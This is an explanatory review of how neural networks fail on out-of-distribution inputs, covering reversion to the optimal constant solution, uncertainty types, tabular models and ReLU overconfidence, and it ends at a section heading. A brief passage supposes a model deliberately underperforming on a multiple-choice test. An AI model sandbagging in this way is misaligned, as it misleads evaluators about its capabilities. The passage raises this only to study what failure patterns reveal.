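# How trained models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and whether their failures become simpler

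## What counts as unfamiliar, uncertain and simpler

A neural network usually does worse on inputs that differ from the examples it learned from. For instance, a medical classifier may be given images from a different hospital's scanner, or a chatbot may be asked about a person who does not exist. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), and their accounts of how models respond to them are not obviously consistent. Some models give nearly the same cautious answer to everything unfamiliar, while others give a confident wrong one. Language models repeat themselves or invent facts. Researchers have repeatedly suggested that in many of these failures, a model that no longer has a good answer falls back on something simpler.

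If models fail in simpler ways on unfamiliar inputs, how a model fails a test might help people work out why it failed. But "unfamiliar", "uncertain" and "simpler" each have several meanings, and whether the idea is right can depend on which meanings are used.

### A network as a fitted function

A neural network is a function f with a large number of adjustable parameters. To train it, engineers choose a loss L, a number that measures how bad an output is when the right answer is y, and adjust the parameters step by step to make the average loss over N training examples small:

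(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Only training examples appear in this sum. The network's behavior on any other input is a by-product of its architecture and of the solutions that training tends to find.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the gap with a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose we have seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule f(x) = x fits. So does f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), if we divide the result by 19 and keep the remainder. At 0 the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values at 0. Any learner that predicts the value at 0 better than chance has an inductive bias, a preference among functions that did not come from these three observations.

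Networks compute in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list at a given layer is the network's representation (or features) of the input at that point. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a cat-dog classifier gives logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Logits of 14 and 11 would give the same probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, measures how spread out the probabilities are. With two classes and base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when the classes are equally likely. The 95–5 prediction has an entropy of about 0.28 bits. A language model makes the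 same kind of prediction with every token (a word or piece of a word) as a class, and it writes a sentence by predicting one token after another.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. The formal definition compares distributions instead of single inputs. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses a very broad definition, which counts test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise such definitions and distinguish four kinds of data that are all called OOD, partly because researchers who make progress on one kind can easily believe it applies to the others.

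Two cases matter most for what follows. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays put: P(x) differs from training and P(y|x) does not. A pencil sketch of a cat is an odd input for a network that learned from photographs, but "cat" is still the right answer. Under semantic shift the input belongs to no class the model has. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the case of an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier. Every answer available to that classifier is wrong, so the most one can hope for is an output that signals doubt. (The correct answer to a familiar input can also change, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists separately as concept shift.)

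There is no standard measure of how far inputs are from the training data, so Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) built one for their experiments in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They ran equal numbers of training and test images through an existing image network to get representations, then trained a simple classifier on these to tell the two groups apart. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the average probability this classifier gives to test images being test images. It is 0.5 when the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly.

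The score works reasonably well for the datasets in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but they point out that a harmless subset of the training data can also score high. For example, suppose a training set has ten equally common classes, one of them automobiles, and the test set contains only ordinary automobiles. The network should do well, because it has seen thousands of similar pictures. But automobiles are ten times as common in the test set as in training, so by Bayes' rule an ideal discriminator gives each picture a probability of 10/11 of coming from the test set. The score is therefore about 0.91, even though none of the pictures is unfamiliar.

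Other measures of unfamiliarity also have faults. One is how probable an input is under the training distribution. But if the training data follow a bell curve around 0 and the new data all lie very close to 0, the new points get nearly the highest density possible, even though the new data as a whole are distributed very differently. Another is distance between representations inside the network. Li and colleagues tried this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the useful directions in that space depend on which unfamiliar images one wants to detect. Restricting the measurement to the 32 directions best suited to one OOD dataset improved detection on that dataset but made it clearly worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals.

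A claim such as "predictions become more cautious as inputs get further from training" could be true under one measure and false under another.

### Difficulty is a separate matter

Inputs far from the training data are also not always harder than inputs close to it. For a network trained to read handwritten digits, a typed 7 looks different from every training example, but it may still be easy if the network relies on the strokes that identify a 7. A hurried scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 comes from the training distribution, yet nobody can read it reliably.

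Li and colleagues found this mismatch in real images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, any of which could reasonably be the label. Classifiers are unusually uncertain about these photographs, which is reasonable, even though the photographs are as familiar as any others. Photographs of striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, yet classifiers were no less certain about them than about ordinary ImageNet photographs. The striped images only look easy from the classifier's output. Unlike the typed 7, they have no correct label for the classifier to give.

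In a clearer example from text, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, gave language models the opening of a list of 25 manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami, a real artist, and then the same opening with the invented name Haru Tanemura. Only the name differs, but the second prompt has no correct continuation.

### Uncertain about what?

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the usual distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or better modelling could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. For example, no amount of training would let a model reliably predict how a fair coin will land.

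The most common way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately uses several models that all fit the training data. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which grows as the models disagree, counts as epistemic. If ten networks are given a blurred photo of an animal and each assigns 50% to cat and 50% to dog, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If five assign 100% to cat and the other five assign 100% to dog, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The averaged prediction is 50–50 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

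The distinction is less clear than this suggests. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case much like the second one, in which a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models that flatly contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. Under a third definition, it depends on how much training data lay near the input. *Position* also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so an estimator labelled "epistemic" may measure much the same thing as one labelled "aleatoric". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) likewise finds contradictions in the two-way view, but keeps the idea that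 uncertainty which new data would resolve is epistemic in a meaningful sense, which is enough for discussing fallbacks.

Ivgi and colleagues try to create uncertainty rather than estimate it. In one of their prompts, the model has to list 25 colours in the Olympic rings. The rings have only five, so from the sixth line on there is no correct colour left to add, and Ivgi and colleagues attribute any wrong answers that follow to epistemic uncertainty. This seems right for questions about obscure people, but it is more debatable for the rings, because the model may have learned all five colours and be failing because the request is impossible, not because of a gap in its knowledge.

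A model's lack of knowledge is also distinct from the uncertainty its output expresses, and this distinction matters more for the rest of the argument. Softmax probabilities compare the known classes with each other. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an airplane, the two probabilities must still add up to one, and if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, one of them will be high. In language models, this mismatch can arise midway through a text. Ivgi and colleagues note that once a model has settled into a fallback behaviour, that behaviour may raise the logits of certain tokens. A model that has written the same line ten times can give very high probability to writing it again, even if it has no information about the question. Low entropy then reflects confidence about the next words rather than about the facts.

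### Three senses of "simpler"

Ivgi and colleagues call repetition the simplest fallback and hallucination (plausible but false content) the most complex. Kang and colleagues describe outputs that drift towards a constant, a different property that also sounds like simplification.

In one sense, a model's behaviour is simpler when its output depends less on the input. In the limiting case, the model gives the same output for every input. The constant output that minimises average training loss is called the optimal constant solution.

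Behaviour can also be called simpler when the rule behind it takes less computation, or when the network learns that rule earlier in training. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but isn't the one the designers intended. Shortcuts are often simple in this sense while still depending heavily on the input. People tend to assume that rules needing less computation are learned earlier, but this isn't always so.

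In the remaining sense, an output is simpler if it has a shorter description, so a thousand copies of one word are simpler than a thousand-word essay. But the length of a description depends on the language used. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever one already favours, so "simple" can end up meaning "preferred". The thousand copies are simpler than the essay in any ordinary language, but when two outputs are closer in complexity, which one is simpler may depend on the language.

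A list of the Olympic ring colours shows how far the senses diverge. Suppose three models have each listed the five real colours and have twenty lines left to fill. The first writes "red" twenty times. The second continues with other colours, such as orange, purple and pink. The third writes "I don't know any more", as it does for every list it cannot finish.

- By dependence on the input, the last model is the simplest, since its sentence is the same for colours, planets and manga. The repeater's word still comes from the prompt or from its own list: ask about planets and it would repeat a planet.
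- By cost and order of learning, the repeater is the simplest. Copying the line above takes little knowledge, and Ivgi and colleagues found that an early checkpoint of the language model Pythia-6.9B, after 2–4 billion tokens of training, mostly repeated facts, while later ones repeated less and invented more. Admitting ignorance looks like the *hardest* of the three by this standard, because the model has to register that it has run out. On the questions with invented names, none of the Pythia models abstained.
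- By length of description, "red, twenty times" and the stock sentence are both short and the invented list is long, unless the describer happens to own a paint catalogue with those twenty colours in that order.

An honest "I don't know" therefore ranks as simplest, most complex or near the bottom, depending on which sense of "simpler" is used. The claim that models fail more simply when uncertain can't be tested until that sense is specified.

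### Four claims

The broad suggestion that systems fall back on simpler behaviour also runs together several claims that need different evidence.

1. Failures are predictable. Someone who knows the training data, the loss and the kind of shift can say in advance what form the failure will take.
2. Failures are simpler, in a stated sense, than the behaviour they replace.
3. Failures come in a fixed order. As uncertainty grows, one form gives way to the next in the same sequence each time. Ivgi and colleagues report such an order within a single text, from invention through degenerate text (patterned or reworded repetition) to plain repetition.
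4. Failures reveal their cause. The pattern tells an evaluator why the model failed.

Any of these can hold without the others. A model that extends a straight line far beyond its data fails predictably, but its output still depends on the input as much as it does within the data. A model that settles on one constant answer, but a different one each time engineers retrain it from a new random start, fails in a simple but unpredictable way. An order could also be regular but run from simple to complex.

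The fourth claim is the most demanding because it requires different causes of failure to produce different patterns. For example, a model might answer "A" to every question on a multiple-choice test. This failure is simple in all three senses and easy to predict after a few questions, but the model could be unable to do the task or deliberately holding back. If both kinds of model would fail this way equally often, the pattern is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

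## Reversion to a constant prediction

Kang and colleagues argue that the outputs of deep networks approach a single constant as inputs become less familiar. If they are right, these failures would be simple, and anyone who knows the training labels and the loss could work out the constant in advance.

### The best constant answer

The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the constant output with the lowest average training loss:

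f\* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

This is the ordinary training objective with the input removed. The answer depends on the loss L.

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network gave to the right class. If a fraction pₖ of the training labels belong to class k, then a constant prediction q has an average loss of

−Σ pₖ log qₖ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

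The first term on the right is the entropy of the labels, which doesn't depend on q. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the OCS is the label frequencies. For example, a classifier trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs has an OCS of 70% cat and 30% dog.

With squared error, the average loss of a constant prediction f is (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − f)². Its slope in f is −(2/N) Σ (yᵢ − f), which is zero when f is the mean label.

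Some networks output a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and train on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². Whatever σ is, the best constant μ is again the mean label. If S is the average squared distance of the labels from that mean, and v is σ², the average loss is log v + S/v. Its slope with respect to v, 1/v − S/v², is zero when v = S, so the OCS is a bell curve with the mean and variance of the training labels. (The appendix to Kang and colleagues' paper labels S with the symbol for the standard deviation, but S is the variance.) For example, if a network learns to predict age from equal numbers of faces aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, its OCS has a mean of 40, a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14.

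Kang and colleagues describe the OCS as the maximally cautious prediction. That description is reasonable when the labels vary a lot, but not in general. If 99% of the scans in a medical training set are healthy, the OCS gives "healthy" a probability of 99%, and a network that reverted to it would predict "healthy" with high confidence on every unfamiliar scan. An earlier workshop version of the work, by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, was titled *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*. The later title replaces "cautiously" with "predictably", which seems the better word.

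### The experiments

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each network on held-out data from its training distribution and on shifted data. Because the shifts are covariate shifts, every test input still has a correct answer among the network's possible outputs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes | The same classes with synthetic corruptions | ResNet20 |
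| ImageNet, cut to 200 classes | Artistic renditions, and separately sketches | ResNet50 |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | Other subtypes of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | Other subtypes of the same classes | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| SkinLesionPixels, skin images | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
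| UTKFace, faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces | VGG-style |

The image models are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across a picture. DistilBERT is a compressed version of the language model BERT and the only transformer on the list.

For the six datasets with class labels, one set of networks learned to classify inputs using cross-entropy loss, and another learned to predict rewards, in a task described below, using squared error. For the skin and face datasets, the networks output a bell curve.

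Kang and colleagues measured how close a network was to its OCS by averaging the KL divergence between each prediction and the OCS over the test inputs. For the reward models, they averaged the squared distance instead. If cats and dogs are equally common in training, the OCS is 50–50. A prediction of 95–5 is then about 0.7 bits away from it, and a prediction of 60–40 is only about 0.03 bits away.

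Because they averaged the distances and not the predictions, a small average distance means that individual predictions are close to the constant. A classifier that was certain of "cat" on half the unfamiliar pictures and certain of "dog" on the other half would have an average prediction of exactly 50–50, but its average distance from the OCS would be 1 bit, the largest possible in this example.

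Kang and colleagues plotted this distance against the OOD score of each test set. They found a clear trend across all three losses, with predictions closer to the OCS when the test data were easier to tell from the training data. They repeated each training run five times, so the trend does not depend on a single random start. However, predictions can follow this trend without reaching the OCS.

The distances are only comparable if the test sets have similar mixes of labels, as Kang and colleagues note. Suppose 90% of the training labels are A and 10% are B. A confident and correct "A" is only 0.15 bits from the OCS, while a confident and correct "B" is 3.3 bits from it. A test set with a larger share of As would then appear to show reversion even if the network got every answer right.

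The other reason is that Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection alone could move the predictions towards the OCS. This was the only test on text and the only one with a transformer, so the evidence for reversion is much stronger for convolutional image networks than for language models.

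### Do the outputs just shrink?

A less interesting explanation for the classifier results is that unfamiliar inputs may make all of a network's outputs smaller. If every logit moves towards zero, the softmax probabilities approach a uniform distribution, which is the OCS when the classes are equally common. We would then learn little about the training labels from the match with the OCS.

The Gaussian models distinguish the two explanations. Kang and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR10, and then showed them sixes at increasing angles of rotation and automobiles under increasing amounts of noise. If the outputs merely shrank, the predicted standard deviation would shrink along with everything else, and the network would become *more* certain about the strangest images. The predicted variance rose instead, towards the high value in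 the OCS. (The argument needs the network to output the standard deviation itself, which is how Kang and colleagues write it. A network that outputs the logarithm of σ would give σ = 1 when its outputs are zero, and that could be an increase.)

The reward models provide similar evidence. Their OCS is −3.5 for each class, as the worked example below shows, whereas outputs that were only shrinking would end up at 0. On noisy images of automobiles, the outputs moved towards −3.5.

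### How the input loses its influence

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the part of the signal that comes from the input fades as it passes through the network, and what remains is close to the optimal constant solution (OCS).

At each layer, a network multiplies the features φ by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias is the same for every input. A weight matrix usually amplifies some directions much more than others, and amplifying directions that familiar inputs don't use does not reduce the training loss.

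A toy version of the age-guessing network shows what can follow from this. Suppose each layer keeps the first of two features and multiplies the second by 0.1. A familiar face has the features (20, 0), and an unfamiliar one has (0, 20), a vector of the same length. After two layers, the familiar face has (20, 0) and the unfamiliar one has (0, 0.2). If the guessed age is the sum of the two features plus a bias of 40, it is 60 for the familiar face and 40.2 for the unfamiliar one. Halving the original features of both faces changes the first guess to 50 and the second only to 40.1. The guess for the unfamiliar face barely depends on the input and is very close to the mean age in training.

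In real networks, Kang and colleagues checked each step of this.

1. *Alignment.* They took the directions that a layer's weight matrix amplifies most, its top singular vectors, and measured what share of the squared length of the features lay along them. In the toy network this share is 1 for the familiar face and 0 for the unfamiliar one. In the trained networks it fell as the digits were rotated further and the photographs became noisier.
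2. *Size.* They computed the average of ‖Wφ‖² on unfamiliar inputs and divided it by the average on training inputs. In the later layers this ratio fell consistently as the shift grew, and it fell further with each additional layer.
3. *Constants.* They set the features at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases from that layer onwards could affect the output. The result was close to the OCS, both for a classifier and for a reward model.

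They ran these checks on a four-layer MNIST network and a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10. They found similar trends in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. The normalisation result is useful because these layers rescale the features inside a network, which might have undone the shrinking.

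The third step is the one that most needs explaining. Nothing in the training objective asks the network for a sensible output when its features are zero, since that may never happen in training. Linear regression gives some idea of why the output might be sensible anyway. If the prediction is w·φ + b and the loss is squared error, the best bias is

b = (mean label) − w·(mean features)

When the features average to zero, the bias is exactly the mean label, which is the OCS, but otherwise it can be quite different. ReLU features are never negative, so their average is usually above zero, and a ReLU network's biases are not generally guaranteed to match the OCS. Experiments found that they came close in these networks.

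Kang and colleagues' evidence for the mechanism is also mostly correlational. They found that features shrank where predictions reverted to the OCS, but they did not, for instance, restore the features to their usual length to see whether the predictions moved away from it again. The exceptions they found do fit the account, because features grew in the cases where predictions moved away from the OCS, which involve adversarial images and one kind of noise.

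### What the theorems prove

Kang and colleagues also analyse the mechanism mathematically, in a simpler setting. They use ReLU networks with L layers and no biases. These networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. The labels are +1 and −1, the inputs have length at most 1, and the loss is exp(−y·f(x)). Training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

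The first result concerns familiar inputs. Suppose the network fits every training example with a margin of at least γ, meaning that y·f(x) ≥ γ. Then, with high probability and enough training data, the average length of the features at any layer is at least roughly γ/C₀, where C₀ limits how much all the layers together can amplify a signal. This is because layers with limited amplification can't produce a large output from small features.

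For unfamiliar inputs, the argument starts from earlier work showing that gradient flow on such networks favours small weights. In a network that is deep and wide enough, this pushes each weight matrix towards rank one, so that it passes on a single direction and suppresses the rest. Kang and colleagues' theorem considers what happens if, at some layer, the unfamiliar features have an average length of at most ε along that one direction. The average size of the output is then at most about

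C₀(ε + C^(1/L) · √((L+1)/L))

where C is another constant. This is weaker than the surrounding discussion suggests. As the number of layers L grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1, not 0. C₀ has to be at least 1, because inputs of length at most 1 must produce outputs of at least 1 on the training data. The bound as printed therefore allows unfamiliar inputs to produce outputs as large as the margin on familiar ones, even when ε is zero.

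However, an intermediate step in the proof gives a better bound, with √(C^(2/L)·(L+1)/L − 1) in place of the second term. This expression does go to zero as the network gets deeper. With C = 2 and 100 layers, it is about 0.16, compared with 1.01 for the term in the theorem. So a version of the theorem that supports the intended conclusion seems achievable, at least for very deep networks.

The rank-one argument requires training to reach the global optimum of a problem that minimises the size of the weights, but the earlier results that Kang and colleagues rely on guarantee only a stationary point. More importantly, the theorem holds only if unfamiliar features miss the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, reasoning that training never optimises the network on such inputs.

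A last result applies to networks with a single bias b added to the output. After training, b is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. If the margin points have the same proportion of positive and negative labels as the whole training set, b has the same sign as the OCS, and both are zero when the labels are balanced. But the result doesn't determine the size of b. With three positive labels for every negative one in both sets, the OCS for this loss is ½ ln 3, or about 0.55, while b could be any positive number.

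The limit on the length of the inputs also matters. In a ReLU network without biases, making an input 1,000 times longer makes the output exactly 1,000 times larger, which is the opposite of reversion. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a network made of ReLU-like pieces is linear in each region of its input space and continues the line of its outermost region indefinitely. This is compatible with reversion because rotation, blur and a change of drawing style alter the pattern in an image but keep its pixel values in the usual range, so the input doesn't move indefinitely far in one direction.

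### Abstaining by default

If a network reverts to its optimal constant solution (OCS), its designers can try to choose a loss for which the OCS is a safe action. Kang and colleagues test this with selective classification, in which a system may decline to answer.

Take CIFAR10, which has ten equally common classes. The system gets +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One approach is to train a network to predict the reward for each of these eleven actions, using squared error, and then take the action with the highest prediction. The OCS is the average reward of each action. Any given class is right for a tenth of the pictures, so its average is

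0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

and the average for abstaining is 0. On a clear, familiar photograph of an automobile, the network should predict about +1 for "automobile", −4 for the other classes and 0 for abstaining, and so it answers "automobile". If its predictions revert completely, it sees −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and so it abstains.

The system starts abstaining well before its predictions fully revert to the constant. If the prediction for the right class moves a fraction t of the way from +1 to −3.5, it becomes 1 − 4.5t. The system abstains when this drops below zero, which happens once t is more than 2/9.

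The other approach is an ordinary classifier that outputs the most probable class. Its OCS is 10% for each class. It cannot abstain, however uncertain it is, because "abstain" is never the label of a training picture. If it is only guessing, it scores −3.5 per picture on average.

On CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, the reward predictor and the classifier received similar rewards on familiar data. As the shift increased, the reward predictor abstained more often, the classifier almost never abstained, and the gap between their rewards widened. Kang and colleagues also included an "oracle", a classifier whose abstention threshold they calibrated on the unfamiliar test data, to show roughly how well a system could do. The reward predictor's rewards were much closer to the oracle's than to the ordinary classifier's.

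This is good evidence that the loss affects what a network does with unfamiliar inputs, but weaker evidence about whether reward prediction is the best way to get caution. Naming a class that has probability p of being right earns 5p − 4 on average, so a system should answer only when p is above 80%. One could apply that threshold to an ordinary classifier without calibrating it on unfamiliar data, and the classifier would also abstain if its probabilities reverted towards 10%. Kang and colleagues don't report this comparison, and they say their method is probably not better than the best existing ones.

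The safe default also depends on the mix of classes in the training data. If 90% of the training pictures were automobiles, the average reward for always answering "automobile" would be 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, which is better than abstaining. A reward predictor that reverted to its OCS would then answer "automobile" for everything it didn't recognise.

### Tabular models

A network can also revert to a constant prediction without its features fading. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are transformers that take a table of labelled rows, called the support set, and predict labels for new rows without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) argue in *When to Trust a PFN* that in the far limit such a model gives every unfamiliar row the same prediction. This result is part of the theory behind their proposed method for detecting harmful shifts.

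The argument depends on attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. The model scores the similarity between the new row and each labelled row, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the labelled rows' features. With three labelled rows and scores of 5, 0 and 0, the first row gets about 99% of the weight, so the average depends heavily on which row the new one resembles. With scores of 0.1, 0 and 0, the weights are about 36%, 32% and 32%, which gives nearly a plain average of the table. If a new row isn't especially similar to any labelled row, the model computes this plain average, so all such new rows get the same prediction.

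Nguyen and colleagues prove this by assuming that the scores become flat for unfamiliar rows, which they call an idealisation. The underlying theory covers a single layer of attention, while TabPFN and TabICL have several. They also take a limit in which the new and old data no longer overlap at all, a far more extreme shift than those in typical benchmarks. They ask readers to treat the conclusion as "the limit point of a trend", not as a description of any experiment.

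Even so, the flatness assumption is strong. Two distributions can be close together without overlapping. If the table covers people aged 20 to 40 and the new rows cover people aged 41 to 60, a 41-year-old is still more like the table's 40-year-olds than its 20-year-olds. Distance doesn't guarantee flat scores either. In the formula that Nguyen and colleagues use, the scores are proportional to the vector that encodes the new row, so making that vector 50 times longer turns scores of 0.1, 0 and 0 into 5, 0 and 0. For a very distant row, the model could therefore put nearly all the weight on one labelled row. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the model encodes extreme values.

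The proposition also establishes less than Kang and colleagues claim for their networks. It shows that the predictions approach a constant, which is the output of the model's last layer when given the average features. It does not show that this constant matches the label frequencies in the table, so the constant might not be the OCS.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that once a model gives the same answer to everything, its accuracy is just the frequency of that answer in the new data. For example, they consider a model that predicts whether people have high incomes and is then applied to women, who have high incomes less often in that dataset. Always answering "low income" could be more accurate for women than the model's usual predictions were for the original group. In a dataset of forest types, by contrast, the shift is to high elevations where a few subalpine species dominate, and a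 constant answer that suited the original mix does badly. The model fails in the same way in both cases, but its accuracy would drop only in the second.

### Larger models

The largest networks in Kang and colleagues' experiments are a ResNet50 and DistilBERT, both small by current standards, and the result for tabular models is a theorem about a limit. Whether today's much larger models revert to a constant in the same way is an open question. It also isn't obvious how to pose that question for a modern chatbot, because the OCS is defined for one loss and one set of labels, while a chatbot is trained in several stages with different objectives, each with its own best constant. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when reversion will occur, or how far it will go, even for the networks they studied.

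## Extreme and overconfident predictions

Kang and colleagues found that networks' predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, had already proved that a ReLU classifier assigns almost 100% confidence to one class far enough from the training data, in nearly any direction. The two results are compatible, though they seem opposed, and the same network can behave in both ways on different inputs.

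### Why certainty grows with distance

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it along a ray from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the input cannot return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many, it eventually enters one that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate as the multiplier grows.

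Suppose a classifier has two logits that start equal and grow by 0.5 and 0.2 per unit of distance. At distance 10 they differ by 3, and softmax gives the leading class a probability of about 95%. At distance 30 they differ by 9, and the probability is about 99.99%. Dividing all the logits by 10 doesn't prevent this, because the classifier then reaches the same probabilities at distances 100 and 300.

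The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as long as they use ReLU or its "leaky" variant. It requires that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, and it doesn't establish how large they must become.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error approaches a straight line. The gap between its slope and its final slope shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitely small steps. But they also trained ordinary networks of various depths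 and widths, and straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly (R² above 0.99).

This makes the failure easy to predict. For example, Rocha and colleagues consider a network trained on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3. The curve's slope near x = 3 is about 6, so the network continues along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 it predicts about 27, but the right answer is 36. The prediction keeps changing as the input moves away from the training data, whereas a classifier's answer far from the data depends on the input's direction but hardly on its distance.

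### Confidence on images

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how confident image classifiers are on unfamiliar pictures. The table shows the average probability that classifiers with ordinary training assigned to their top class. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

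| Training data | Familiar images | Other image datasets | Noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49–82% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72–73% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 74–80% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53–59% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

The classifiers are less confident on other datasets and on noise than on familiar images, as Kang and colleagues would expect. But their confidence is still far above that of a uniform prediction, which is 10% for the first three classifiers and 1% for the last, so predictions can move towards the constant and stop well short of it. The CIFAR-10 classifier is also more confident about noise than about photographs of other things, although noise looks much less like its training data.

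Hein and colleagues made the adversarial noise by starting from a noise image and adjusting its pixels, within limits, to raise the classifier's confidence. The resulting images still looked like noise to a person, but the classifiers labeled them with almost complete confidence.

Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem's construction by scaling up random noise until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. These inputs are mostly not valid images, since many pixel values are above the maximum. But when they brought the values back into the valid range, the classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images, so limiting the range of the inputs doesn't rule out extreme confidence. Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and then capping it puts about 88% of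 the values at the maximum, which makes the picture nearly white.

### Where reversion failed

Kang and colleagues report two cases where their hypothesis fails. In one, they made adversarial versions of MNIST digits by changing each image in a direction that increases the classifier's loss. The altered digits were further from the training data by their measure, but the classifier's predictions were further from the optimal constant solution (OCS). The altered digits also produced larger features than the originals at every layer they measured. Kang and colleagues suggest that the adversarial changes align with the network's weights, which would amplify the signal instead of letting it fade.

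The other failure involves the network that predicts ages from faces. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, the network's features shrank and its predictions moved towards the OCS. When they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the OCS, with the predicted ages rising as the noise increased. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

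This explanation fits both cases, since blur removes fine texture and impulse noise adds it. But they offer it only as a hypothesis and say they aren't sure why the two corruptions differ. One could test the hypothesis by training a network on faces whose texture is unrelated to age. If it is right, impulse noise should not make that network guess older ages.

If it is right, we also can't classify a corruption as "reverting" or "extreme" without knowing what the network learned. Their CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions moved towards the OCS on noisy images of automobiles, but the same noise might make predictions more extreme in a network trained to rate surface roughness.

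### What separates a constant from an extreme

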